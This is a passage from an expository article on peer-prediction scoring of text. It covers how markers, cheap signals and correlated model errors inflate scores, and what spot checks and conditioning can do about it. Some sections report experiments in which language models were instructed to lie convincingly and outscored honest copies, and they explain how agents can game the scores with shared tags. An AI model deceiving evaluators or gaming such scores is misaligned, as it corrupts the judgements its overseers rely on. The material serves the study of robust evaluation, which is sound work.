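| pattern injection | +0.11 | 5.4 | +0.21 | −0.9 | +0.965 | 3.6 |
| *average change* | +0.072 | −1.48 | +0.209 | −2.05 | +0.316 | −0.19 |

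Pattern injection raised all three scores, as the mathematics of shared noise predicts, and it had the largest effect of the four changes on TVD and GPPM. It also reversed the ranking for the entropy difference, with problematic agents scoring higher on average than good-faith ones (effect size −0.9).

The same markers had the opposite effect on a language model that judged the summaries directly, lowering its ratings by 0.34 when it could see the original story and by 0.48 when it could not. The judge seems to have treated the markers as clutter, whereas the correlation-based scores counted them as shared content. But the judge was no more reliable, since its effect size fell from 2.70 to about 0.6 even when it could see the story.

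Constant padding raised the entropy-difference estimate by 0.20. This increase is an error in the estimate, because text that never changes shouldn't add any mutual information. The error probably arose because the predicting model had no information that the padding was constant. It therefore assigned the padding a low probability in a report read alone and a high probability after the same padding had appeared in a peer's report, and the estimate counted the difference as shared information.

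Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, derived a limit on how much errors in estimating mutual information can raise an agent's expected score when it alters only its own report. If the estimate is always within ε of the true mutual information, the alteration can raise the expected score by at most 2ε. They call this a strong condition, since the estimate must also be accurate for altered reports, which may be unlike any text the critic handles well.

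### Why scores rose while discrimination fell

If a marker added the same amount to every agent's score, the effect size would not change. GPPM came close to this under pattern injection, where its average score rose by 0.965 but its effect size barely changed.

A marker can lower the effect size by narrowing the gap between the groups. In the last section's example, a one-bit tag raised everyone's TVD score but shrank the gap between careful readers and guessers from 0.32 to 0.07, because a bounded score has less room to rise near its maximum.

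The effect size, d, also falls if the marker makes scores more erratic. Suppose the groups' averages are 0.3 apart and the spread within each group is 0.1, so d = 3. If a critic gives uneven credit for the marker, adding independent variation with a spread of 0.3, the total spread becomes √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32. The gap between the averages is still 0.3, but d falls to 0.95.

Neither mechanism produces a reversal, which requires the problematic agents to gain more from the marker than the good-faith agents do. Report length may be one reason they gain more. Robertson and Koyejo averaged log-probabilities per token, and a marker makes up a larger share of a short report. On the news articles, the faithful summaries averaged 106 words and the tersest ones averaged 15.

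Robertson and Koyejo also report the *AUC*, the area under the curve of true positives against false positives. It is the probability that a randomly chosen good report scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Under the four changes, the TVD score's AUC stayed between 0.71 and 0.76.

The AUC describes single items, while the effect sizes of 5 or more evidently reflect scores averaged over many comparisons, which removes most of the noise. The two results would otherwise seem to conflict, because effect sizes that large would imply an AUC above 0.999 if the scores followed a bell curve. After the tampering, a scorer with hundreds of items could still separate the groups easily, but on a single item the same score would rank a bad report above a good one about a quarter of the time.

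The choice of domain also makes the TVD score look better. Before tampering, its effect size was higher on the Reddit stories than in any of the other nine domains, so the effect size could fall by 1.48 and still be large. For paper reviews, it started at only 1.82.

### What a finite sample can certify

Robertson and Koyejo's theorem about certifying mutual information from a sample also led them to expect that TVD, because it is bounded, would resist tampering better than Shannon mutual information. Certifying a value means calculating a number that, at a chosen confidence level, does not exceed the true mutual information, whatever the distribution of the reports.

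Let N be the number of sampled pairs of reports, 1 − δ the confidence level, and k any positive whole number. Define M = 2kN². With probability at least 1 − δ − 1/k, the certified value is no higher than

f(M)/M + (1 − 1/M) f(0)

where f is the function that defines the measure. For Shannon mutual information, f(t) = t log₂ t and f(0) = 0, so the ceiling is log₂ M. For TVD, f(t) = ½|t − 1| and f(0) = ½, so the ceiling is 1 − 1/M. With N = 1,000 and k = 20, M is 40 million. The Shannon ceiling is then about 25 bits, and the TVD ceiling is less than a ten-millionth below 1. Doubling the sample raises the Shannon ceiling by only 2 bits.

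The proof compares two distributions that can't be distinguished using a sample. The first is the true distribution, which we assume is spread over a vast number of possible report pairs. The second keeps the probabilities of the kN² most common pairs and divides the remaining probability equally among the next kN². Because the second has only M possible pairs, its Shannon mutual information can't exceed log₂ M.

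In both distributions, the pairs outside the most common kN² are so rare that a sample probably won't contain any of them twice. With the numbers above, each has a probability of at most 1 in 20 million. There are 499,500 ways to pick two draws out of 1,000, so the chance that any rare pair repeats is at most 2.5%. If none repeats, the two samples look the same to a scorer who assumes nothing about the reports and only counts repetitions. The scorer's answer must therefore hold for both distributions, and a value above log₂ M would be false for the second.

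David McAllester and Karl Stratos studied this limit for Shannon mutual information in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2020). Robertson and Koyejo's proof uses the same approach and extends it to every f-mutual information.

Because of the theorem, someone who claims that two long reviews share 60 bits cannot support this with 1,000 pairs of reviews unless they assume something about how people write reviews. With language-model scorers, such assumptions are implicit in what the model has learned about text.

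But the theorem does not limit gaming. Agents who append an 8-bit tag to careful reports share 8.32 bits, far below the ceiling of 25, and their TVD score of 0.996 is also below its ceiling. The tag creates real mutual information, so the score would stay inflated with a larger sample.

The experiment also only partly supports the prediction. TVD lost 20% of its effect size, compared with 82% for the entropy difference. But GPPM lost only 5% even though it is unbounded like the entropy difference, so something other than a bound on the score must have protected it. Robertson and Koyejo call this result surprising.

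### Dishonest models in a group of four

Qiu and colleagues tested cases where several participants are dishonest at once. They used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and told one, two or three of them to give false but extremely convincing answers. They used a further prompt to remove any passage in which a copy admitted that its answer was false. Before predicting the target's answer to a new question, the expert saw three earlier questions with both the source's and the target's answers.

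With Mistral-7B as the expert, the honest copies scored higher than the deceptive ones when one of the four copies was deceptive, and lower when two or three were.

The result was different with the much smaller SmolLM-360M (360 million parameters). Honest copies still scored higher when half of the group was deceptive. With three deceptive copies, Qiu and colleagues found mixed evidence when they compared the scores of different participants in the same run. They also compared each participant's score with the one it would have received by switching between honesty and deception while the others' answers stayed the same. By this measure, honesty led to higher scores overall in every group, even with three deceptive copies.

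Qiu and colleagues explain the advantage of a weak expert by comparing it to a weak juror, who depends on witnesses more than a capable juror who can work out most of the case alone. A misleading witness therefore does more damage to the weak juror's judgment and receives a lower score.

A separate test fits this account. The correlation between score and correctness was 0.10 with a 360M expert and −0.16 with a 7B expert, so an expert of Mistral's size may do badly even when nobody has arranged a deceptive majority. The correlations for single answers were generally low, and even a 7B language-model judge reached only 0.24.

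The result doesn't show that a weak expert protects against shared noise, though. Qiu and colleagues say a weak expert gives better scores because it relies heavily on the source's answer. This reliance could also increase the reward for a shared marker, since even a small model can copy a string of characters from one report to the next.

The deceptive models did not coordinate, although Qiu and colleagues describe this experiment as a test of collusion. Each model received the same instruction and answered separately, so any similarity between their lies came from the question, the instruction and their identical weights. The experiment therefore shows that dishonest agents can gain just by being numerous, but it does not test how much more they could gain by agreeing on what to say.

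Robertson and Koyejo's summaries suggest that the number of bad reports matters mainly when those reports resemble each other. In that experiment, 15 of the 29 instructions called for problematic work, yet good-faith agents scored far higher before the tampering. The problematic agents went wrong in different ways. One changed the facts, another reversed the emotional tone, and a third filled in a template, so their reports had little in common except what they preserved from the original text. Qiu and colleagues gave all their deceptive copies the same instruction, which made it easier to predict one copy's false answers from another's.

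Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover deception by one participant at a time, not collusion. They write that their test shows the method may sometimes be prone to collusion when deceptive participants are in the majority. They hope for future guarantees like those for Byzantine fault tolerance, a computer system's ability to keep working correctly as long as no more than a certain number of its components fail or misbehave.

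### Newer models and adaptive agents

The agents, critics and experts in both studies were 2024 models, far weaker than those of late 2026. A newer critic might recognise a marker as irrelevant, or it might detect subtler regularities and reward those too. Newer agents would also be better at finding patterns the critic responds to.

More recently, Xu and colleagues tested a wider range of manipulations in *Scoring Rules!*, which compares correlation-based scores with language-model judges on seven datasets, including reviews from ICLR 2026. They rephrased reports, added empty filler, and made opinions more positive, more negative, more hedged or more extreme. The judges agreed best with human ratings, but these manipulations could raise the marks they gave. The correlation-based scores were considerably more robust. The best of these scores was a new variant of TVD that splits the peer's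 report into separate statements, checks whether the agent's report supports each one, and subtracts the support for statements about an unrelated item.

These manipulations changed only the report being evaluated, not the peer's, so they couldn't create a shared marker. In earlier experiments with GEM, Xu and colleagues also changed only one review, adding fixed filler, and found no significant rise in its score. Robertson and Koyejo found that constant padding did raise scores, a difference one would expect if they padded both reports. But the difference could also arise because GEM rewrites reviews before scoring them, which may remove the filler.

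*Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (2026) tests whether Prelec's method helps to pick the right answer when the respondents are language models that are not trying to game it. Four models judged 871 code review items, and every variant of the method was about one percentage point less accurate than a simple majority vote.

The researchers chose each of these manipulations in advance and applied it with a rule or a prompt, and no agent saw its score and tried again. Robertson and Koyejo raised the TVD score by 0.11 with their markers, but they had not searched for markers that would influence their critic especially strongly. An agent that received the score as feedback could try many markers and keep those that worked.

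## Signals that are easy to see and irrelevant to quality

The researchers supplied the markers in those experiments, but ordinary essays already have features that can serve the same purpose, such as their length. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) worked out how such features affect peer grading.

In their model, each student can observe a high-quality signal about an essay, which is the careful judgement the teacher wants and takes effort to form, and a second signal that takes no effort. In the simplest version of the model, the effortless signal is unrelated to the essay's merit and looks the same to every student. Examples are the number of grammatical mistakes in an essay and, for restaurant reviews, the decor, which a reviewer can describe without eating there.

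If half of the essays are long and length is unrelated to merit, students who pass the long essays and fail the short ones score 0.50 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. That is the same score the shared coin gave, and higher than the 0.32 that careful readers get.

### Coordinating without an agreement

Students can coordinate on length without discussing it, whereas agents who hash a title must first agree on the rule. Length is obvious to every student, and "long means pass" is the natural way to judge by it, so each student only has to expect the others to do the same. Suppose Anna would give up 0.05 points to avoid reading an essay. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, she does better by judging on length if she thinks there is more than a 33% chance that Ben will too.

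Experts can also end up suppressing what they know when they are paid to match other people's answers. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives the example of asking people which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine, and someone who knows this may still write "Florida". The paper's example from peer grading is an essay by a top student, written in impeccable prose but containing large conceptual errors. Graders who check only the name and the grammar will agree on the wrong grade.

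Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) point out in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* that tasks often come with details such as a category or difficulty level, which naturally influence how even well-meaning graders turn an impression into a verdict. Graders could also base their reports on the first word of each essay and still receive the highest possible payment. Frongillo and colleagues write that such behaviour "seems impossible to fully rule out".

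It is less clear whether people do this. Gao and colleagues describe experimental results on peer prediction as mixed, with participants reporting truthfully in several studies but colluding on uninformative answers in another.

### What a scorer cannot learn from reports alone

Gao and colleagues proved that no improvement in the scoring formula can solve the problem in general. Their argument has three premises:

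- The mechanism calculates every reward from the agents' reports and nothing else.
- The mechanism is *universal*, meaning that it works for any group of three or more agents and requires no advance knowledge of how their careful judgements vary together.
- The agents can observe at least two signals about each item, and the mechanism could elicit either one. That is, if everyone else reported that signal honestly, each agent would do best to report it honestly too.

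One equilibrium *Pareto dominates* another if every agent earns at least as much in it and at least one agent earns more. Designers of peer prediction mechanisms want honest reporting of the high-quality signal to dominate every other equilibrium. Theorem 1 shows that every universal mechanism fails to achieve this in some environment.

The proof swaps the two signals. Consider a mathematics class in which careful graders always agree on a proof's merit but agree on its neatness only 82% of the time. In an essay class, careful graders agree on merit 82% of the time and always agree on length. A mechanism that receives only reports gets the same table from students who report merit in the mathematics class as from students who report length in the essay class. It must pay both groups the same, so if it pays more for merit than for neatness in the first class, it pays more for length than for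 merit in the second. More generally, whenever one pattern of reports pays better than another, there is a possible class in which the better-paid pattern comes from the signal that is easy to see and irrelevant to quality. If every pattern pays the same, honest reporting can't dominate.

Theorem 2 also accounts for effort. Here the two signals can have identical patterns of agreement and so earn identical rewards. Students who report the easy-to-see signal avoid the effort of reading, so all of them are better off than if they reported honestly.

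The theorems prove that such classes exist, but not that every class is like this. If students agree about merit much more often than about anything they can see at a glance, honest reporting may still score highest. However, Gao and colleagues note that agents who see a description of an item can always create a good signal with little effort by hashing the description. If the hash has *n* equally likely values, reporting it scores 1 − 1/*n* under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule and under its exact-match extension to several grades. That is 0.5 for pass or fail and 0.8 for five grades, and no noisy judgement can score as high.

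The second premise may look like the weak point, since a teacher often knows something about how students grade. Gao and colleagues defend it on practical grounds. They think it extremely unrealistic that a designer would know the distribution in detail, and nearly all the mechanisms in the literature are universal. (The method of Miller and colleagues is an exception.)

Knowing the distribution wouldn't help much anyway. Suppose the teacher knows that careful readers agree on 82% of essays and therefore refuses to pay any pair that agrees on all of them. Without reading anything, Anna and Ben can base their verdicts on each essay's length, then each reverse a random 10% of them. Their reports now agree on 82% of essays, and the whole table is identical to that of two careful readers, so no rule that uses only the reports can pay the two pairs differently. This arrangement may be unstable,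 because under a rule that rewards agreement each of them would gain by making fewer reversals. But the example makes the first premise the crucial one. To favour merit over length, the scorer needs information about the essays from outside the reports, such as a trusted evaluation of some of them or a record of every essay's length.

### Paying for agreement with spot checks

A teacher can usually have someone reliable mark a few essays. In the scheme Gao and colleagues recommend, a teaching assistant marks each essay with probability *p*. If the assistant marks an essay, the students who graded it earn a reward that depends on how well they agree with the assistant. Otherwise, they receive a fixed amount W whatever grade they gave.

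Let *y*_read be the average reward on a checked essay for a student who reads it, *y*_glance the best average reward for a student who does not, and *c* the cost of reading. The average payoffs per essay are

reading: *p* · *y*_read + (1 − *p*) W − *c*

not reading: *p* · *y*_glance + (1 − *p*) W

The fixed amount cancels, so reading pays as soon as *p* exceeds

*p* = *c* / (*y*_read − *y*_glance)

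In the running example, suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time, makes errors independently of the students, and is compared with them by Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. A careful student earns 0.32 on a checked essay, and a student who judges by length earns 0. With a reading cost of 0.05, the minimum rate is 0.05/0.32, or about 16%, so the assistant has to mark about 160 of every 1,000 essays. Other students' reports do not enter the calculation, so reading is the best choice even for a student who expects everyone else to judge by length.

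Giving unchecked essays a peer prediction score instead of a fixed amount increases the number of checks needed here, even though the score adds a further incentive. Careful students earn 0.32 − 0.05 = 0.27 per essay, whether or not the assistant checks it. Students who go by length earn nothing on checked essays but 0.50 on unchecked ones. Students as a group earn more by being honest only if 0.27 is more than 0.50 × (1 − *p*), so the assistant must check more than 46% of essays. If the score is mutual information in bits, students who go by length earn 1 on unchecked essays, and the assistant must check more than 73%.

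| Payment for unchecked essays | Checks needed before honesty pays better than length | Checks needed before reading pays even if everyone else goes by length |
|---|---|---|
| fixed amount | 16% | 16% |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's score | 46% | 67% |
| mutual information, in bits | 73% | 80% |

The last column is higher for the two peer prediction scores because a student who reads while everyone else judges by length gives up the score on every unchecked essay. The checks must make up for this loss as well as for the effort of reading.

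Theorem 3 of Gao and colleagues generalizes the comparison. Suppose that, with free effort and no checks, it is an equilibrium for everyone to use their best effortless strategy, and that this equilibrium pays better than honesty. Then making honesty the best-paid equilibrium under a mixed scheme takes at least as many checks as making it each student's best choice under fixed payments. Gao and colleagues show that every universal mechanism they know of meets this condition, provided that the cheap signal takes each value equally often and the checks use the rule above. (For mechanisms that also ask for forecasts, they add a mild restriction on how the mechanism scores them.)

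The condition can fail when students don't agree much on the easy signal. If neatness is the only thing they can judge at a glance and they agree on it just 60% of the time, going by neatness earns 0.10 and reading earns 0.27, so students do better by being honest even without any checks. Peer prediction can therefore still be useful when students don't agree much on anything easy to see, but the teacher would have to know that this is the case.

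Spot checks are also limited when an easily seen signal partly tracks merit, because the signal narrows the gap between *y*_read and *y*_glance. If going by grammar matches the assistant's verdict on 75% of essays, it earns 0.25, the gap shrinks to 0.07, and the required rate of checking rises to 71%. If it matches on 78%, the gap is 0.04, which is less than the effort of reading, so even checking every essay would not be enough. The teacher could halve the required rate by doubling the reward for agreement. This is easy with badges or points but harder with money, or with grades that have a maximum.

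Some of the same researchers had already used spot checks with fixed payments for peer grading in a large class, and they report that the system worked well over three years.

### Removing the cheap signal from the score

The scorer's other option is to measure the cheap signal and pay only for what two reports share beyond it. Conditional mutual information does this. Write S for length, X for Anna's careful verdict and Y for Ben's. If both students report length, their score is

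I(S;S|S) = 0

because nothing about Ben's report is uncertain once the scorer knows the length. If both report merit, which is independent of length, their score is

I(X;Y|S) = I(X;Y) = 0.32

Students who append length to an honest verdict gain nothing either, since I(X,S;Y,S|S) is also 0.32. With Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the scorer gets the same effect by comparing long essays only with long ones and short essays only with short ones. Students who go by length then agree on 100% of both shared and different essays, so they score 0. Careful readers still agree on 82% of shared essays and 50% of different ones.

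Kong and Schoenebeck's mechanism obtains the cheap signals from the graders. They assume that a grader who has read an essay carefully also knows what a hasty grader would think of it. The mechanism therefore asks for the grader's own evaluation and, optionally, for one or more superficial ones, such as a score for grammar. It then adds up separate payments for each level. In their example the levels are length, writing and quality, and Anna earns

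α_length · I(Anna's reports; Ben's length report)
+ α_writing · I(Anna's reports; Ben's writing report | Ben's length report)
+ α_quality · I(Anna's reports; Ben's quality report | Ben's length and writing reports)

The weights α let the scorer pay much more for quality than for the other two. Anna can't raise her payment by distorting what she observed, whatever Ben reports, because the data processing inequality applies to each term. If the weights are large enough to make careful reading worthwhile for at least two graders, each grader does best to put in as much effort as the payment justifies.

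The example also indicates how little information may remain after the conditioning. Good quality and good writing coincide in 80% of the essays. Graders recognise length without error, writing with 90% accuracy and quality with only 70%. Two careful graders share 1.34 bits of information about an essay, of which length accounts for 1 bit and writing for 0.33, while quality adds only 0.017. Under ordinary mutual information, a grader who skips the argument and looks only at length and writing earns 99% of what a careful grader earns. To make reading the argument worthwhile for graders at the lowest total cost, the weight on quality has to be about 760 times the weight on writing. With such a large weight, an error of 0.01 bits in estimating the quality term would change a careful grader's payment by nearly 60%.

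Methods for scoring text can put the easily seen signal into the prompt, as GSPPM and GEM-S do with a paper's abstract. Lu and colleagues proved that this narrows the gap in scores between a superficial review and no effort. If the abstract contains everything a superficial reviewer knows, that reviewer scores no higher than one who makes no effort, and the guaranteed advantage of a careful reviewer over a superficial one stays the same.

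Lu and colleagues replaced each of 500 human reviews of ICLR papers with a review that GPT-4 wrote from the paper. Scores fell by an average of 0.14 standard deviations under GPPM and 0.36 under GSPPM. Xu and colleagues ran a more direct test with reviews that a model wrote from the abstract alone. Replacing human reviews with these lowered the GEM score by 0.19 standard deviations and the GEM-S score by 0.57. A GPT-4o judge preferred the abstract-only reviews to the human ones by 0.72.

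The choice of what to condition on can also change who ranks first. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, several large models outscored human reviewers, even after conditioning on the abstract. When the synopsis also included the strengths and weaknesses stated by a paper's authors, human reviewers scored highest. Xu and colleagues suggest that models repeat what the authors concede, while human reviewers leave it out to save time. If so, the second ranking is closer to what an editor wants, but that judgement depends on what reviews are for, which the score doesn't measure.

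### Crowd workers who consult a language model

People paid to label data can now easily get a signal on almost any question by asking a language model instead of judging for themselves. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) study such workers in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. Software that looks for machine-written text can't detect this practice in multiple-choice labels, which contain no prose. The model's answer, unlike an essay's length, may well be informative, but a company that pays for human preferences does not want a model's preferences instead.

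Zhang and colleagues have the requester ask a language model the same questions. Their score compares two workers as Shnayder and colleagues' method does, but it measures chance agreement only on questions to which the requester's model gave the same label. Workers who copy a model will tend to agree on those questions too, so their agreement adds little to their scores.

The requester, however, cannot see the workers' easy-to-see signal and has only an imperfect copy of it. In the length example, if the teacher's record of length is wrong for 10% of the essays, students who report the true length still share 0.47 bits beyond the record, more than the 0.32 bits of careful readers. Errors in the record matter less with TVD mutual information, the type of score Zhang and colleagues use. At the same 10% error rate, length earns 0.18 and careful reading 0.32, and the two become equal when the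 record is wrong for 20% of the essays.

Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees. The stronger one covers every way a worker could combine their own judgement with the model's label. It requires that, once the requester's label is known, a worker's model label be almost unrelated to the truth and to other workers' model labels. They also show that this requirement is necessary. If two workers' model labels are still dependent once the requester's label is known, the workers can sometimes beat honest reporting by combining their own judgement with the model's label, for example by answering "no" only when both are "no".

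The weaker guarantee covers only "naive strategies", in which a worker answers some questions honestly and copies the model or guesses on the rest. It holds if two humans agree with each other, beyond what the requester's label explains, more than two models do and more than a model and a human do.

Zhang and colleagues checked both requirements on two collections of human labels, using labels from five language models as the low-effort signal. In the first collection, workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. In the second, people had compared pairs of model answers to 10,461 prompts. The stronger requirement failed because conditioning reduced the remaining correlation but did not remove it, even when the worker's label and the requester's came from the same model. Using different models often left much more correlation. The weaker requirement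 generally held when the two models were the same. For example, in the preference data, GPT-4 initially shared more information with a human expert than two experts shared with each other, but after conditioning on a second set of GPT-4 labels, the two experts shared more.

They then replaced some workers with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, guessed at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. On the preference data, a genuine worker outscored a cheat 85% of the time with conditioning and 70% without it. The gap was larger when the mixture of cheats was unfavourable. In the worst tenth of trials, the figures were at most 77% and 43%. On the other labelling tasks, conditioning added only one or two percentage points to the average. When the requester labelled only half of the questions, it still beat the unconditioned score in all but one combination of task and model. Zhang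 and colleagues suggest that a requester who does not know which model the workers use should condition on several candidates in turn and keep each worker's lowest score.

The cheating workers in this test copied the model's answers without trying to evade the score, so the test provides little evidence about workers who combine sources. The five models were also from 2024 or earlier. Zhang and colleagues warn that if models surpass people at a task, the agreement among human labels that the model's answer doesn't explain may no longer reflect the truth, and the score could reward shared human errors.

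### Cheap signals that are not on the list

Conditioning removes only the signals that the scorer has identified. If the teacher conditions on length, students can still base their grades on whether the title has an odd number of letters, and they earn the full 1 bit. Kong and Schoenebeck's mechanism makes this worse because it weights quality heavily. Graders who entered the letter count under "quality" would receive nearly 60 times the payment for careful reading. The guarantee of truthfulness doesn't rule this out, since it assumes that graders observe only the signals in the model.

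The scorer also can't condition on everything the students might see. Xu and colleagues assume that two reviews are independent given the paper, as they would be if the reviewers had nothing else in common. Conditioning on the full text would therefore reduce every review's score to zero, however careful the reviewer. The scorer has to decide which features of an item are superficial and condition only on those.

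Each additional feature also leaves less data in each group. According to *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2022), a course typically has around ten assignments, and each student grades three to six submissions per assignment, for a total of 30 to 60. Sorting these by three yes/no features produces eight groups of about four to eight submissions, too few to estimate reliably how often two graders agree by chance.

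Spot checks don't require a list of the irrelevant signals agents might use. A teaching assistant who reads the essays will agree with grades based on letter count no more often than chance, even if nobody thought to look for that signal. But spot checks require an evaluator the scorer can trust, and people often use peer prediction because they don't have one.

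## Models that agree because they were built alike

Besides seeing the same essay length and title, agents can share the way they learned to judge. Two language models trained on the same text may misjudge the same essays for the same reasons, even if both read carefully and report honestly. These *correlated errors* raise a correlation-based score because they make the reports depend on each other beyond what the truth explains.

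### What a shared mistake earns

Anna's and Ben's errors have so far been independent. Suppose instead that Anna and Ben are two models from one developer. Each is still right 90% of the time, but Ben now also gets wrong half of the essays that Anna gets wrong. They now both get the same 5% of essays wrong, up from 1%, and they agree on 90% of essays, up from 82%.

| Share of one model's errors that the other also makes | Correlation of errors | Agreement | Mutual information | TVD mutual information | Mutual information given the truth |
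|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 0 | 82% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 90% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The score rises from 0.32 bits to 1 although neither model has become more accurate. The middle row produces the same table of verdicts as two independent readers who are right 95% of the time, and the last row produces the same table as two perfect readers. Even two less accurate models, right only 80% of the time, score higher than Anna and Ben's original 0.32 bits once they share more than 55% of their errors.

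Shared errors also affect rankings. Suppose three models in a group of ten share half of their errors, and each model's score is its average over the other nine. If all ten are right 90% of the time, those three each score 0.37 bits and the other seven each score 0.32. An unrelated model that is right 92% of the time would still rank just below those three.

The data processing inequality offers no protection, because the errors are already in the agents' signals.

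### How much language models' errors overlap

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Counting only these cases keeps two accurate models from looking similar because both are right. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

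In the second collection, agreement on errors was about 7 percentage points higher between models from the same developer, and about 8 points higher between models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when their developers and architectures differed. Outsiders can't always tell whether two models are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

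Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a similarity measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. For the models that share half of their errors, the result is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The full measure, CAPA, also uses the probability that each model gives to each option, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, compared each model with models from other developers in its band, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. They also found that language models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after controlling for accuracy. A scorer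 without an answer key can't calculate CAPA, because it depends on the models' accuracies.

More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 a set of 400 response pairs with known answers and asked which response in each pair was better. The three models were right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In the running example, a correlation of 0.56 would raise the score from 0.32 bits to 0.60. Among six frontier models, errors correlated about as strongly between models from different developers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

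The causes are less clear. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a 2026 study of forecasting, lists overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and similar architectures as possible explanations. Hossain and colleagues tested one kind of fine-tuning by using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train three small models to predict preferences. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so this step alone does not explain the frontier models' figure.

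### What counts as too much agreement

Some questions are harder than others, and this alone makes errors coincide. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data used in Kim and colleagues' study with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Most of the excess correlation shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative.

However, Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so a mistake every model makes can make a question look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost independent. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other developers, some of which got the "hard" questions right. They also proved that a detailed enough account of hidden factors can explain away any dependence.

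Studies that measure difficulty in other ways find that it explains less. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Grouping items by how much the people disagreed explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy of independent voters. When Hossain and colleagues accounted for difficulty, measured by the errors of weaker models, the correlation among frontier models on the same task hardly changed.

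The dispute matters less for a correlation-based score than for these studies, because shared difficulty also raises the score. Suppose half of the essays are easy enough that Anna and Ben are always right, and on the other half each is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Each is still right 90% of the time overall, but their score is 0.37 bits instead of 0.32.

The choice of baseline matters more for open-ended text. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 requests with no single right answer, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They measured similarity by comparing *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The average similarity between two different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, while randomly paired responses scored 0.1 to 0.2.

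Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs mostly answer different requests. Two responses to the same request that express different ideas already have a typical similarity of about 0.7. The original pairs still passed a threshold of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remained. But it is hard to say whether this much convergence is unusual without a sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors for time, and about 80% compared it to a river, as people have done since antiquity.

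The same objection applies to correlation-based scores for text, because their shuffled pairs also come from different items. Two models that both write about rivers get credit for answering the same request and for having the same idea. A model with a fresh metaphor gets credit only for answering the same request.

### Why separate runs are not independent

Some designers of peer prediction for language models assume this problem doesn't arise. In *Peer Elicitation Games*, a method from Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), one model answers questions and three others judge whether the answers are correct. DMI, the determinant-based score described earlier, sets the judges' payments, and the judges adjust their verdicts over several rounds to earn more. The paper assumes *conditional independence*, meaning that once the truth is known, one judge's verdict gives no further information about another's.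 Chen and colleagues argue that this holds naturally because the judges are "instantiated independently and process inputs separately".

A model's verdict depends on the essay, the model's *weights* (the numbers it learned in training) and the random numbers it uses to pick its words. Running two models separately gives them different random numbers, which removes shared sampling noise but doesn't change their weights. Two copies of one model that always pick the most likely word would give the same verdicts, including the same mistakes, even when run separately.

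Judges with different weights can still make correlated errors if their training was similar. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model with different random seeds, and their errors had a correlation of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, two of the three judges were versions of Qwen, and so was the model whose answers they judged.

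The proof that honesty scores best in this method does not assume conditional independence. The assumption matters when agreement is treated as evidence of correctness, and Chen and colleagues do this by taking the judges' majority vote as the answer. This worked well on three of their four tests. For example, accuracy on a set of difficult science questions was 87%, compared with 78% for the best alternative method, so the judges' errors there must have differed enough for the vote to be useful. On the hardest test, GPQA, the majority was right only 23% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

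### Two cases where an irrelevant feature won

The risk of rewarding consistency instead of truth came up earlier in research on *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Contrast-consistent search, a method published by Burns and colleagues, trains a probe to find out what a model knows without using any correct answers. It shows the model each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". If the probe gives these versions the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, training minimises

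(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

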